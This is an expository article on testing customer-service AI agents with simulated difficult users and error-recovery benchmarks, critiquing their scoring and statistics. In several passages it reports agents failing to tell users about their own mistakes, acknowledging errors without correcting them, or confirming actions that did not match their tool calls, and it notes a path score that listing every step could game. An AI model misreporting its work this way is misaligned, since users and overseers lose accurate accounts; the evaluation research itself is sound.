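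Suppose a customer asks to change her phone package. If she has no contract, or her contract carries no penalty, the agent should make the change. If there is a penalty, the agent should make the change for a calm customer but transfer an unhappy one to a human employee. The full procedure has 36 valid paths, and Shi and colleagues generated extra conversations for paths that came up too rarely.

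The agent receives the procedure as text. At each turn, it returns a structured record with its labels for the customer, the steps it followed, the action it chose and a reply of at most 40 words. The simulated user's prompt has slots for what the customer wants, her personality and her level of intensity:

| Level | The simulated customer |
|---|---|
| Zero | Wants something the agent can provide, is friendly and accepts recommendations |
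| Weak | Has a complication or a mild criticism, such as an unpaid bill or an unclear request |
| Strong | Is angry or has an emergency, and demands an immediate solution |

### Three judges and a rule engine

An *LLM judge* is a language model that labels or grades a conversation. Shi and colleagues used three of them to label the customer's wishes and mood in each scored turn, and took the majority vote as the correct label. A program called the rule engine then combines these labels with the company's records and follows the graph to the correct action. If two of the three judges label the phone customer unhappy and she faces a penalty, the correct action is to transfer her, and an agent that changes her package instead is wrong.

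The *logic score* compares the agent's record with these answers:

Logic = 0.4 × labels + 0.4 × path + 0.2 × action

The judges also grade each reply for language, human warmth, useful content, customer satisfaction and obedience to instructions. The average of their grades is the *chat quality* score. The overall score is 80% logic and 20% chat quality.

The weights penalize wrong actions lightly. An agent that gets every label and step right but always chooses the wrong action still gets a logic score of 80 out of 100. The path score counts how many of the correct steps appear in the agent's list and doesn't penalize extra ones, so an agent could get a full path score by listing every step in the procedure.

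Shi and colleagues describe the correct answers as deterministic, but this holds only after the judges have voted. If two judges take a sarcastic "wonderful" literally, the rule engine will return the wrong action, and an agent that noticed the sarcasm will lose marks. Angry messages are probably harder to label than friendly ones, so these errors may become more common as intensity rises.

When Shi and colleagues had Qwen models grade one another, the models tended to favour their own replies, and some were much stricter than others. A vote among three judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but it can't correct a mistake that two or three of them share. Shi and colleagues report no comparison between the votes and human labels.

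### Polite replies and wrong actions

Averaged over the 27 models, logic scores fell as intensity rose, while chat quality barely moved:

| | Zero | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.2 | 67.0 | 59.8 |
| Chat quality | 63.1 | 63.0 | 61.2 |
| Replies in the wrong format | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.7% |

Shi and colleagues call this "empathy resilience", because the agents stay polite while they make more procedural mistakes. A customer sees the reply but not the procedure behind it, so an agent might apologise warmly, change her package when it should have transferred her to an employee, and still leave her satisfied. A manager who read only the messages might not notice the mistake. A test with a single overall grade could miss it too, which is a good reason to score logic and chat separately.

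The agents were less steady than the average suggests, though, because increases and decreases in chat quality largely cancel out. From zero to strong intensity, chat quality rose from 55.2 to 63.6 for parcel deliveries, but fell from 60.1 to 53.3 for phone packages and from 67.9 to 60.0 for property services. In property services, the logic score rose while chat quality fell, the opposite of empathy resilience.

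Chat quality includes useful content and obedience to instructions, so it isn't purely a measure of manners either. Each of its five parts closely follows the total, with an R² above 0.9, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the measure is consistent. It could also mean that the judges form one general impression of a reply and mark every part similarly, in which case we can learn little about politeness in particular from the score.

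The increase in format errors may come mostly from two models. Llama-3.1-8B returned unreadable records 44.33% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 8.92%, while 22 of the other 25 models did so less than 1% of the time. If every model produced about the same number of records, those two account for roughly 85% of the errors.

Shi and colleagues also found what they call an "execution gap". On average, the agents got 72.9% of the labels right but chose the correct action only 41.7% of the time. For shop refunds, the figures were 88.0% and 29.5%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models understand the customer but can't work out what to do next.

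Part of the gap is arithmetic, because the label score averages over separate labels, while an action may depend on getting several right at once. If an agent gets each label right 72.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get three labels all right only 39% of the time. Label mistakes alone could therefore bring the success rate for actions close to the actual one, even if the agent never misread the procedure.

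This explanation works less well for shop refunds. At 88.0% accuracy per label, success would have to depend on getting nine or ten labels right for the rate to fall to 29.5%. The agents are more likely to be failing to follow the procedure there, unless their labeling mistakes are concentrated in whichever label decides the refund. Giving them the correct labels and scoring only their actions would show which explanation is right.

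### Did the hostility cause the drop?

The logic scores for each kind of work make the overall decline look much less regular:

| Logic score | Zero | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel deliveries | 84.0 | 59.5 | 54.5 |
| Online courses | 78.1 | 76.7 | 62.0 |
| Shop refunds | 74.8 | 69.7 | 58.1 |
| Phone packages | 67.7 | 72.6 | 55.2 |
| Property services | 64.4 | 60.3 | 68.8 |
| Airline refunds | 46.3 | 63.2 | 60.3 |

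Only the first three decline at every step. Agents handling property services did best with the most hostile customers. Agents handling airline refunds did worst with the most cooperative ones, scoring 46.3, the lowest in the table. Parcel deliveries account for about half of the average decline. Without them, the average falls from 66.3 to 60.9 instead of from 69.2 to 59.8.

Shi and colleagues suggest that the cooperative airline customers asked trivial questions, which some powerful models overcomplicated, while the customers at the weak level gave the models a clearer task. That may be right, but it attributes the scores to the customers' requests rather than their behavior.

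The same problem affects the whole scale, because the level changes the customer's request as well as her temper. A cooperative customer may have an ordinary question about a payment, while a strongly adversarial one may be reporting a safety hazard. These requests lead to different parts of the procedure, some with more conditions than others, so an agent could score lower at the strong level even if the customer's anger had no effect on it.

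The customer's mood can even change which action is correct. An agent is right to change the package for the phone customer who faces a penalty if she is calm, but not if she is angry. The two conversations then test different tasks, even if every fact about her account is the same.

The results therefore support only the claim that conversations at the strong level were harder on average for these models, all of which date from early 2026 or before. They don't show how much of the difficulty came from hostility. The strong conversations may still be useful for choosing between agents, because the scores of good and bad models were further apart there than at the zero level. To make that choice, a company doesn't necessarily need to know why a conversation is hard.

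### From a number to a sentence

Some testers describe their simulated users with continuous numbers, which allow finer distinctions than three levels. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that gives each simulated customer 12 behavioural traits, such as patience and assertiveness, with values between 0 and 1.

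A program classes each value as low (below 0.35), medium, or high (0.70 and above), and gives the language model a prewritten sentence for that level, not the number. Customers with a patience of 0.36 and 0.69 therefore get the same sentence, while a customer at 0.70 gets a different one. The program also adds a little random noise to every trait so that customers with the same profile aren't identical, and this moves 14.7% of the traits into a different level. A graph of an agent's success against patience would look continuous, but it would compare only three sentences. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses five levels, from very low to very high, but extra levels help only if the model behaves differently at each one.

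Khedar and colleagues separate the customer's character from the wording of her request, which can be simple, deliberately vague, or something in between. With a technically skilled customer, agents reached the goal in 72.1% of conversations when the request was simple and 54.8% when it was vague. With an error-prone customer, the rate fell from 61.2% to 36.5%. The gap between the two customers grew from 10.9 points to 18.3, although Khedar and colleagues say that the two effects simply add up. Vague requests seem to do more damage when the customer also makes mistakes, which a scale that changes everything at once can't reveal.

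Khedar and colleagues' test of emotion has the same weakness as the levels in *SAGE*. The program raises a customer's frustration by 0.25 if she is disputing a charge. The same character pushed back against the agent 23% more often in disputes than in ordinary checkouts. They attribute the difference to the change in emotion, but a dispute gives even a calm customer more to push back about. They acknowledge that they haven't separated the difficulty of a character from faults in the simulation, which would require people to check the simulated customers' messages.

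A setting that changes the simulated user's behaviour may not change it evenly. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (workshop paper, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Zhang, Ling and colleagues built simulated sellers to test an agent that enrols sellers in a service. They started from business metrics, using synthetic data with the statistical properties of real sellers' records. Each simulated seller has seven adjustable personality settings, and ten adversarial characters target five ways agents tend to fail.

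Zhang and colleagues measured how each setting affected various features of the sellers' behaviour. In 41% of the combinations of setting and feature, the effect was large (*Cohen's d* above 0.8), meaning that the feature's average differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations between two values of the setting. But only 19% of the combinations showed a strong linear correlation, so moving a setting from 0.2 to 0.4 might barely change the seller's behaviour, while moving it from 0.4 to 0.6 might change it a lot.

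A scale can still be useful when its linear correlation with behaviour is weak. The behaviour may level off or change suddenly at one point, with the levels still in the right order. A reversal, where a seller with a higher impatience setting acts more patiently, is worse. Plotting the behaviour at each setting shows which of these has happened.

Even if the steps between levels are unequal, the settings can still help a company choose an agent, as long as every agent faces the same characters. Zhang and colleagues found that a plain agent failed with 61% of the adversarial characters, and one that wrote out its reasoning failed with 50%. Agents that kept an explicit record of the conversation's state reached the goal 75% to 77% of the time.

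### Changing the model's activations

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every *token* (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called *activations*. He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, introduced TraitBasis, which makes a simulated user more difficult by changing these numbers directly. They assume that a trait such as impatience corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that shifting the activations in that direction makes the text more impatient.

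To find the direction, He and colleagues take pairs of replies to the same message, one showing the trait and one not. In one pair, an agent asks a customer to deactivate an old device. The sceptical customer doubts that this will fix the problem, while the ordinary customer agrees to try. The model reads both replies, and a program averages the activations over all the tokens in each one:

P = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

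Here, L is the number of tokens and h is the list of activations for each token at a given layer. The program subtracts the ordinary reply's average from the difficult reply's average, then takes the mean of these differences over n pairs:

v = [(P₁ difficult − P₁ ordinary) + … + (Pₙ difficult − Pₙ ordinary)] / n

Averaging over several pairs should cancel out other differences between the replies, such as subject or length. He and colleagues found that one pair was too few and more than four brought no further improvement, so they used four for each trait.

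This produces a separate *trait vector* v for every layer. To choose a layer, He and colleagues generated ten-turn conversations with each one and asked five people which conversations showed the trait most clearly. While the simulated user writes, the program then updates the activations at the chosen layer:

h ← h + α × v

The number α sets the intensity of a trait. The program multiplies the trait vector by α and adds the result to a token's activations. Suppose a model has only two activations per token, and the activations differ by (2, 0) within one pair of replies and by (4, 0) within another. The trait vector is the average of these differences, (3, 0). If a token's activations are (2, 5), setting α to 0.5 changes them to (3.5, 5), and setting it to 1 changes them to (5, 5). To combine traits, the program adds several vectors, each multiplied by its own α.

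The method needs access to the activations of the model that plays the user, so the tester must be able to run and modify that model. He et al. used Llama-3.1-8B. The agent under test can be any model, because the method doesn't read or change its activations.

The vector can only be as precise as the examples used to build it. In the published pairs for confusion, most of the supposedly confused customers are angry or suspicious. One calls the situation ridiculous, another demands to know why a refund is taking so long, and a third says a link sounds like a scam. The vector probably captures a lot of anger, so if an agent fails with this user, confusion isn't necessarily the cause.

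### Can people tell the levels apart?

He et al. compared TraitBasis with an ordinary prompt and two kinds of training. In full fine-tuning, they trained the whole model on about 13,000 examples of customers with different traits. With LoRA, they trained a small add-on for each trait. Each method produced 240 ten-turn conversations, covering 20 situations and four traits, each at three levels.

People then looked at pairs of conversations, one at low intensity and one at high, and picked the one that showed the trait more strongly. In a separate test, they compared the customer's first four messages with the last four to see whether the trait had changed:

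| Method | Picked the high-intensity conversation | Trait faded | Trait stayed the same | Trait grew stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 75.0% | 94.3% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| LoRA | 68.8% | 86.0% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.0% | 65.7% | 5.0% | 29.4% |
| TraitBasis | 97.5% | 22.9% | 24.8% | 52.4% |

Fading is a serious problem for tests that set intensity by prompt. If the visitor is impatient when she asks for a table but polite by the time the agent turns to her train, the agent has faced a difficult customer for only half the task. TraitBasis probably avoids much of this fading because it changes the activations for every message, whereas an instruction in the prompt gets further from the latest message as the conversation grows.

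The comparison is somewhat uneven because GPT-4.1 played the prompted users and Llama-3.1-8B played the others. In the intensity test, TraitBasis beat full fine-tuning by only 2.5 points, or two pairs out of 80 per method, though it needed just four examples per trait.

The intensity test was also easy. "Low" meant a neutral customer who didn't show the trait at all, so people only had to tell a difficult customer from an ordinary one. They weren't asked to compare medium with low or high. The 97.5% result is good evidence that TraitBasis can turn a trait on, but it doesn't establish three distinct levels of intensity.

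The method also produced much weaker results when He and colleagues repeated the tests with Qwen3-8B playing the user instead of Llama. People picked the more intense conversation 73.75% of the time, and the trait faded in 62.57% of conversations. Full fine-tuning did worse on both measures, at 50% and 72.55%.

With TraitBasis, the trait got stronger in more than half of the conversations, so a simulated customer who starts at medium may finish at high. He et al. regard this as realistic, since customers do get angrier when things go badly. But the raters couldn't always tell whether the agent had given the customer a reason to get angrier, because some of the conversations they saw contained only the customer's messages. The model may instead have been copying its own earlier complaints, much as the simulated users in Davidson et al.'s experiments got stuck repeating requests.

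### What happened to the agents

He and colleagues then used TraitBasis to make the simulated users in τ-bench more difficult. Their version, τ-Trait, keeps the airline and the shop and adds 35 tasks in telecom and telehealth, where patients book remote medical appointments. The table gives the percentage change in each agent's success rate when the user had one of the four traits, averaged over three rollouts per task:

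| Tasks and trait | GLM-4.5 | GPT-4o | Kimi K2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | | | | |
| Scepticism | −11.0 | −6.7 | −11.8 | −22.5 |
| Confusion | −16.9 | −5.0 | −9.5 | −19.2 |
| Impatience | −12.8 | −4.4 | −6.2 | −22.5 |
| Incoherence | −12.2 | −6.7 | −7.1 | −17.5 |
| Average | −13.2 | −5.7 | −8.7 | −20.4 |
| **Shop** | | | | |
| Scepticism | +0.2 | −29.2 | −21.9 | −23.3 |
| Confusion | −5.4 | −34.2 | −45.7 | −44.1 |
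| Impatience | −2.6 | −25.9 | −31.2 | −62.6 |
| Incoherence | −0.5 | −22.9 | −21.4 | −28.3 |
| Average | −2.1 | −28.1 | −30.0 | −39.6 |
| **Telecom and telehealth** | | | | |
| Scepticism | +0.8 | −11.5 | −11.4 | −24.5 |
| Confusion | −16.8 | −14.0 | −18.1 | −30.0 |
| Impatience | −3.9 | −16.9 | −14.7 | −11.5 |
| Incoherence | −2.3 | −8.7 | −4.5 | −13.5 |
| Average | −5.5 | −12.8 | −12.2 | −19.9 |

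Confusion lowered the agents' performance the most, by 21.6% averaged over the four agents and three groups of tasks. The average drop was 17.9% for impatience, 14.4% for scepticism and 12.1% for incoherence. GPT-5 had the largest drops overall, while GLM-4.5 was barely affected on the shop tasks, so a stronger agent isn't necessarily more robust.

The paper's headline figures don't match this table. The abstract gives an average drop of 4% to 20%, but the models' averages over the three groups of tasks range from 6.9% for GLM-4.5 to 26.6% for GPT-5. The introduction and conclusion give a largest drop of 46%, which is Kimi K2's result with confused shoppers, but GPT-5 dropped 62.6% with impatient shoppers. The introduction's list of affected models leaves out GPT-5, so He and colleagues may have added it later without updating these figures. Without GPT-5, the largest drop is 46%, but the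 models' averages range from 7% to 17%, which still doesn't match the abstract.

It is also unclear whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. GPT-4o completed 55% of the shopping tasks with an ordinary simulated user. A 34.2% drop would leave it at 36% if relative to that score, or at 21% if in percentage points. The relative reading is more likely because it fits the results of a second experiment better.

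In that experiment, He and colleagues had their difficult users reword 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs. The average drop was 55.9% for GPT-4o and 66.3% for Kimi K2. These tasks are fixed scripts, so if the rewording leaves out a fact, the agent can't recover it by asking. He and colleagues say the rewording preserved the user's intent, but they don't report checking this.

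### Did the difficult users still pursue their goals?

The same question applies to τ-Trait. Shim and colleagues reran conversations that failed the goal-alignment check, but He and colleagues report no such check for their difficult users. They did compare Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o as an ordinary simulated user. The agent, also GPT-4o, had broadly similar success rates with both, such as 40.0% and 35.2% on the airline tasks. But they made that comparison without the trait vectors, which could easily make a small model worse at following its instructions.

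Two of the published conversations suggest that this happens. In one, a customer wants to downgrade all his business-class flights to economy. His instructions describe him as a bit angry but willing to cooperate. The user with the trait vector gives his user ID and says he won't cooperate with anything else. The agent then processes one reservation and tells him it is done, and he ends the conversation even though he has other reservations to downgrade.

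The agent is also at fault, because its tool call sets the cabin to business instead of economy. But even with the correct cabin, it would have failed the final-state check, because the customer left before it could change the other reservations. An ending check like the one described earlier would have kept him in the conversation.

In the other conversation, a user wants an appointment with a Dr Garcia. The policy forbids the agent from booking without the patient's explicit confirmation. The agent offers several dates, but the user asks about one that has already passed, asks for the details again, asks for a list of next steps, and leaves without choosing an available date. The agent also makes a mistake by first saying that the past date is free, but after that it has no permission to book anything.

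Two conversations are too few to show how often this happened, but they give reason to doubt the size of the drops. If a higher α makes the user both more difficult and more likely to abandon its goal, part of the drop in the agent's score won't be the agent's fault.

### What a sound scale needs

The user's goal has to stay the same at every level, and so does the correct final database state. Suppose the agent books the visitor's table for Saturday. She could object at three levels of intensity:

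| Level | Her message |
|---|---|
| Low | "Sorry, I need Sunday, not Saturday. Could you change it?" |
| Medium | "I said Sunday, not Saturday. Please pay attention and change it." |
| High | "Sunday, not Saturday! How hard can it be? Change it now or I'm reporting you." |

Each message gives the agent the same correction, so a difference in success is more likely to come from the customer's manner. The tester would run every goal at every level and check goal alignment each time. If the correct action under the policy depends on the customer's mood, as it does for the phone customer, the tester should leave the task out or score it separately.

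People also have to be able to tell neighbouring levels apart, such as low from medium. Equal steps in a setting often have unequal effects, so it makes more sense to choose the levels from people's ratings than to space the numbers equally. An LLM judge may not be a safe substitute for human raters. When He and colleagues combined two traits, people correctly identified both in 62.5% of the TraitBasis conversations and 37.9% of the prompted ones. Claude Sonnet 4 identified both in 21.7% and 70.4%, apparently because the prompted users named their feelings, with phrases such as "I'm confused".

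The level also has to last for the whole conversation, but the customer's anger can still change in response to the agent. The *SAGE* prompts ask for a consistent emotion, so an agent gets little chance to calm the customer down. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) argue that testers should hold constant a trait the customer starts with, such as low patience, and let her frustration depend on how the agent treats her.

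They illustrate the problem with a simulated shopper. Shoppers buy one item 80% of the time when an agent recommends it, and another item 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a sale. Suppose a tester trains a simulated shopper on those conversations, each labelled with its outcome, and then instructs it to buy in half of the test conversations. A new agent that always recommends the more popular item should make a sale 80% of the time, but it will score only 50% because the labels fix the outcomes in advance. Labelling a simulated customer as someone who "ends up frustrated" makes the test unfair to a good agent for the same reason.

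Tennenholtz and colleagues propose giving the simulated user a starting mood and a rule for how that mood changes in response to the agent. Shim and colleagues' impatient customers work roughly this way, since each failure or delay makes them more likely to lose their temper. A tester could check that such a user is stable by running it against two scripted agents, one that corrects the Saturday booking immediately and one that never does. The visitor should calm down with the first and get angrier with the second, at about the same rate in every rollout.

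## Testing whether an agent recovers from an error

For the agent to recover from the Saturday booking, either it or the user has to notice the error, and the agent then has to repair it and complete the task. Recovery can fail at any of these steps. If the agent has only written "Saturday" in a message, it can correct itself in the next one, but if it has already booked the table, it has to cancel that booking and make another.

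Here are five conversations the visitor to Cambridge might have:

| The agent's booking | Who notices the error | The repair | The train | Final-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | No error | None needed | Booked | Pass |
| Saturday | The visitor | Cancels Saturday and books Sunday | Booked | Pass |
| Saturday | The visitor | Books Sunday but keeps Saturday too | Booked | Fail |
| Saturday | The visitor | Cancels Saturday and books Sunday, after a long argument | Not booked, because the agent runs out of steps | Fail |
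| Saturday | Nobody | None | Booked | Fail |

An agent that recovers from the wrong booking gets the same pass as one that never made it. The three failing agents also get the same score as each other, although one left an unwanted booking behind, one was too slow, and one never detected its mistake. A developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

An agent can pass a less thorough check while an error remains. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) had agents take over tasks in which an earlier agent had made a mistake. Some of the tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. The original error remained in 40 of the 84 AppWorld runs that passed the task's own tests. Some of these runs left a duplicate payment in place.

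Testers can also count the turns an agent takes to reach each step of its recovery. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) does this for customers who change their goal halfway through, counting the turns until the agent acknowledges the change, makes a relevant tool call and achieves the new goal. The same method works for errors. If the visitor objects at turn 10, and the agent acknowledges the objection at turn 12, cancels the booking at turn 13 and books the Sunday table at turn 15, the counts are 2, 3 and 5.

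Acknowledging a change is weak evidence that an agent will handle the task well. On one set of airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged 92.2% of the changes without transferring the customer to a human, compared with 79.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude did better on the tasks themselves, scoring 69.9% to GPT-4o's 59.5% on a measure that gives partial credit.

### Finding the message that went wrong

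In *dialogue breakdown detection*, people or programs label each agent message by how easily the user could continue the conversation after it. The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a research competition, uses three labels: no breakdown, possible breakdown and breakdown. If the visitor writes "Sunday, not Saturday" and the agent asks whether she needs a hotel, most people would probably label the agent's question a breakdown.

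Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025), in *ChatChecker*, built a testing program around this idea. It needs only a short description of the agent and a way to send it messages, so it works without recorded conversations or access to the agent's code. GPT-4o does the work in three stages:

- It invents simulated users, each with a background, a personality and a task. Standard users behave like ordinary customers. Challenging users may be sarcastic, vague or impatient, contradict themselves, or keep changing what they want.
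- After each conversation, a breakdown detector reads every message from the agent with the conversation before it. It gives a score from 0 (complete breakdown) to 1 (no problem), explains its reasoning and lists the types of error. The list of types comes from earlier research on chat systems, with nine additions for task-oriented agents, such as failing to update information or to ask for clarification.
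- A dialogue rater grades the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on task success, efficiency and other qualities.

Mayr and colleagues tested the detector on conversations that people had already labelled, treating "possible breakdown" and "breakdown" as one label. It correctly classified 66.9% of 1,950 English messages and 84.2% of 3,200 Japanese ones.

In English, a program that always answered "breakdown" would have been almost as accurate as the detector, because people had labelled 65.5% of the messages as breakdowns. It would also have had a higher F1 score, 0.791 compared with the detector's 0.764. Based on the published precision and recall, the detector flagged 82% of the English breakdowns but also about 62% of the messages that people considered fine. In Japanese, it flagged 84% of the breakdowns and only about 15% of the fine messages.

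It was also poor at naming the error. On 2,200 Japanese breakdowns, its list of error types exactly matched the human list in 18.8% of cases and shared at least one type with it in 53.4%. The dialogue rater's grades correlated well with human ratings of casual chat (0.68, where 1 would be the same ranking), but only weakly with ratings of task-oriented conversations (0.22 to 0.27). Newer models may do better at all three tasks.

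Mayr and colleagues then ran simulated users against two agents. AutoTOD handles MultiWOZ tasks, and the Goal-Setting Assistant helps people define a personal goal and plan a first step. AutoTOD's developers had also built a cooperative simulated user, which served as a baseline. The figures are averages for ten conversations, over five runs. The rate per 100 messages comes from dividing the breakdowns by the average number of agent messages:

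| Agent and simulated user | Conversations with a breakdown | Breakdowns | Breakdowns per 100 agent messages | Distinct error types | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AutoTOD** | | | | | |
| Cooperative baseline | 7.2 | 19.4 | 30 | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| Standard | 6.8 | 22.6 | 25 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Challenging | 9.2 | 25.2 | 23 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| **Goal-Setting Assistant** | | | | | |
| Standard | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3 | 3.8 | 0 |
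| Challenging | 6.6 | 30.8 | 13 | 11.8 | 0 |

Challenging users caused far more breakdowns in the Goal-Setting Assistant, even after allowing for their longer conversations. With AutoTOD, they caused more breakdowns in total but slightly fewer per message, so the increase seems to come from the extra length. The most reliable evidence about AutoTOD is its crashes, because nobody has to judge whether one occurred. AutoTOD crashed when its language model produced output in an invalid format. These crashes rose from 0.6 to 4.0 per ten conversations.

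Some of the breakdowns may be the simulated user's fault, since it is hard to reply smoothly to a customer who contradicts herself on purpose. In one published conversation, though, AutoTOD is clearly at fault, because it loses track of a booking request while trying to fix a small problem with the time. A sarcastic visitor to Cambridge asks for a table for two at The Pint Shop on Friday at 7. The agent asks her to write the time differently, and she does. It then asks whether she wants a restaurant, a hotel or a taxi. When she repeats her request, it tells her that The Pint Shop isn't in its database, although it had recommended the place.

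These counts measure how often conversations went wrong, not how often the agent recovered. To measure recovery, a tester would have to follow each breakdown to the end of the conversation and check the database. The detector also has no access to tool calls. If the agent books a table for Saturday but writes "Your table is booked for Sunday", nothing in the message reveals the error.

### Starting with a misunderstanding

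Different agents make different mistakes at different times, which makes their recoveries hard to compare. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) avoid this by starting each conversation with a misunderstanding already in it. The first three messages are fixed: a flawed request from the customer, a reply from the agent, and the customer's response. A live simulated user then takes over and can react to the agent's attempt to repair the misunderstanding, which a recorded user can't do.

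They cover six kinds of flawed request, shown here with the Cambridge visitor:

| Problem | What she might ask | Required recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear reference | "Can you change that to Sunday?", when she has discussed a table and a train | File an internal report and complete the task |
| Several meanings | "Can you move dinner forward an hour?" | File an internal report and complete the task |
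| Contradiction | "Cancel the table, but keep it for six" | File an internal report and complete the task |
| Unsupported action | "Can you order our starters in advance?" | Transfer her to a human |
| Unsupported option | "Can you book a window seat on the train?" | Transfer her to a human |
| Unsupported service | "What will the weather be like on Sunday?" | Transfer her to a human |

For the first three problems, the agent misunderstands the request and the customer objects without explaining, for example by saying "That's not what I meant." For the other three, the agent deals with only the part of the request it can handle, and the customer asks whether it can do the rest. Kim and colleagues built 588 of these openings from 98 τ-bench tasks.

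*Reasoning Inception*, or *ReIn*, is a method for improving recovery without retraining the agent or changing its main instructions, which a company may have spent a long time testing. A second language model reads the conversation, the list of tools, and a list of known errors with a recovery plan for each. If it finds no error, the agent carries on as usual. If it finds one, it writes a short plan for that conversation, and a program inserts the plan into the agent's context as if it were the agent's own reasoning. After "That's not what I meant", for example, the second model might write that the visitor probably meant the table, not the train, and that the agent should apologise, ask her and file a report. The agent then chooses its own actions.

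Without ReIn, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered from almost none of the ambiguous requests and about 20% of the unsupported ones. Every model that Kim and colleagues used to write the plans raised the success rate, although the smallest, with 3 billion parameters, raised it least. ReIn also did better than adding the same recovery instructions to the agent's prompt. But many conversations still failed. In three runs of the 27 airline tasks with several possible meanings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recovered in 18.5%, 25.9% and 25.9% of them, and the tasks it succeeded on often differed between runs.

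The near-zero starting point is partly a result of the scoring. The report tool was new, and the agent's main instructions didn't mention it. An agent that apologised, asked the right question and completed the task would still fail if it didn't file a report. When Kim and colleagues replaced the report tool with a required phrase, "Sorry for the inconvenience", success with ReIn was 0%. The gains therefore show that ReIn can get an agent to follow a recovery procedure that has its own tool, but they are weaker evidence that the agent has become better at resolving misunderstandings.

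ReIn also depends on a list of error types fixed in advance. It still helped when Kim and colleagues left contradictions and unsupported services off the list, but these are similar to the listed errors and need the same recoveries. The list doesn't include booking Saturday when the user clearly said "Sunday". The main results also don't show how often the second model would find errors in a normal conversation, because every conversation they tested opened with an error. When Kim and colleagues let ReIn act at any turn, in the airline tasks only, success improved in most scenarios, so false alarms probably didn't do much harm there.

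### Reversing an action

In the ReIn tests, the agent has misunderstood the customer but hasn't yet changed any records. Dokme and colleagues start later, after the agent has changed something it shouldn't have. They collected 4,568 task attempts by ten models and selected 129 real errors. For each error, they restored the conversation and the database to the moment just after it happened and had other models continue from there. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) covers 14 types of error in 10,626 test cases, but Dokme and colleagues class most of these errors as synthetic. Synthetic errors often come with a failure message, whereas an agent that makes a real error, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, is told that the change succeeded.

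Each of 12 models continued the task after an error at each of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of the mistake, and a repair plan. For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, leave other protected records alone and finish the task. In the τ²-bench tasks, which had a live simulated user, it also had to tell the user about the error.

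The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a plan. Some errors were impossible to reverse, which lowers these figures. But even with a plan, it recovered completely from only 13 of the 18 τ²-bench errors that had a known fix. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten of the 18 but never recovered completely, because it never gave the user what they had originally asked for.

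Eleven of the 12 models corrected no τ²-bench errors without a full repair plan, even when told exactly which action was wrong. Some also acknowledged errors without correcting them. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs on the fixable τ²-bench errors but corrected none of them.

Corrections don't always last either. In the BFCL tasks, which use a fixed series of requests, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with a plan later undid the correction. A tester who stops checking once the visitor's new booking appears could miss the agent cancelling it while handling her train.

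A slow recovery is harder to score, because the number of turns doesn't show how much the delay matters to the customer. GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries took a median of 11 model calls without a plan and 15 with a plan that required it to explain the error and ask before correcting it. Many customers would want an agent to ask before it changes their booking again, so the shorter recovery isn't necessarily better. A final-state check scores both the same, while a tight step limit could fail the more careful agent. Reporting the number of turns alongside the success rate at least lets a company decide how much delay it will accept.

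### Errors that nobody mentions

If the visitor doesn't notice the Saturday booking, the agent has to find the mistake itself. Most of the models tested in *SecondChance* rarely admitted such errors. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the mistake in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. A language model labelled these acknowledgements, and Dokme and colleagues didn't check its labels against human judgements, but a few wrong labels couldn't explain a gap this large.

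A cooperative simulated user can hide this weakness. AutoTOD instructs its cooperative user to be patient and remind the agent to correct its mistakes. This user does part of the agent's work, as does the easy user in EgoBench. Kim and colleagues make their simulated users less helpful by keeping their objections vague, but the customer with an ambiguous request still always objects. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real customers often don't say when they are dissatisfied.

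A tester could measure how much the user is helping by starting several conversations from the same wrong booking. One visitor would say "I said Sunday", another would say only "That's not right", and a third would thank the agent and ask about trains. If the agent succeeds only with the first visitor, it can correct a booking when told what is wrong but can't find the mistake itself. The test with the third visitor is fair only if the agent can see the mistake, for example because the booking tool's confirmation shows "Saturday".

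### Transfers to a human

Sometimes an agent can't reverse its mistake. If the restaurant tool has no way to cancel a booking, the agent should tell the visitor what happened and transfer her to someone who can help. Testers disagree about how to score this:

| Test | How it scores a transfer |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Success if the request is unsupported, failure if it is ambiguous |
| Rana and colleagues | Never a recovery |
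| Dokme and colleagues | Partial credit if the agent has corrected the error but can't finish the task |

The same transfer could therefore count as a success in one test and a failure in another. Strict rules can also penalise sensible behaviour. In one ReIn conversation, a sick passenger wants to change her ticket, but the airline doesn't allow it. The agent offers to cancel the booking under her travel insurance or to transfer her, and she chooses to cancel. The test counts this as a failure because the agent didn't transfer her immediately.

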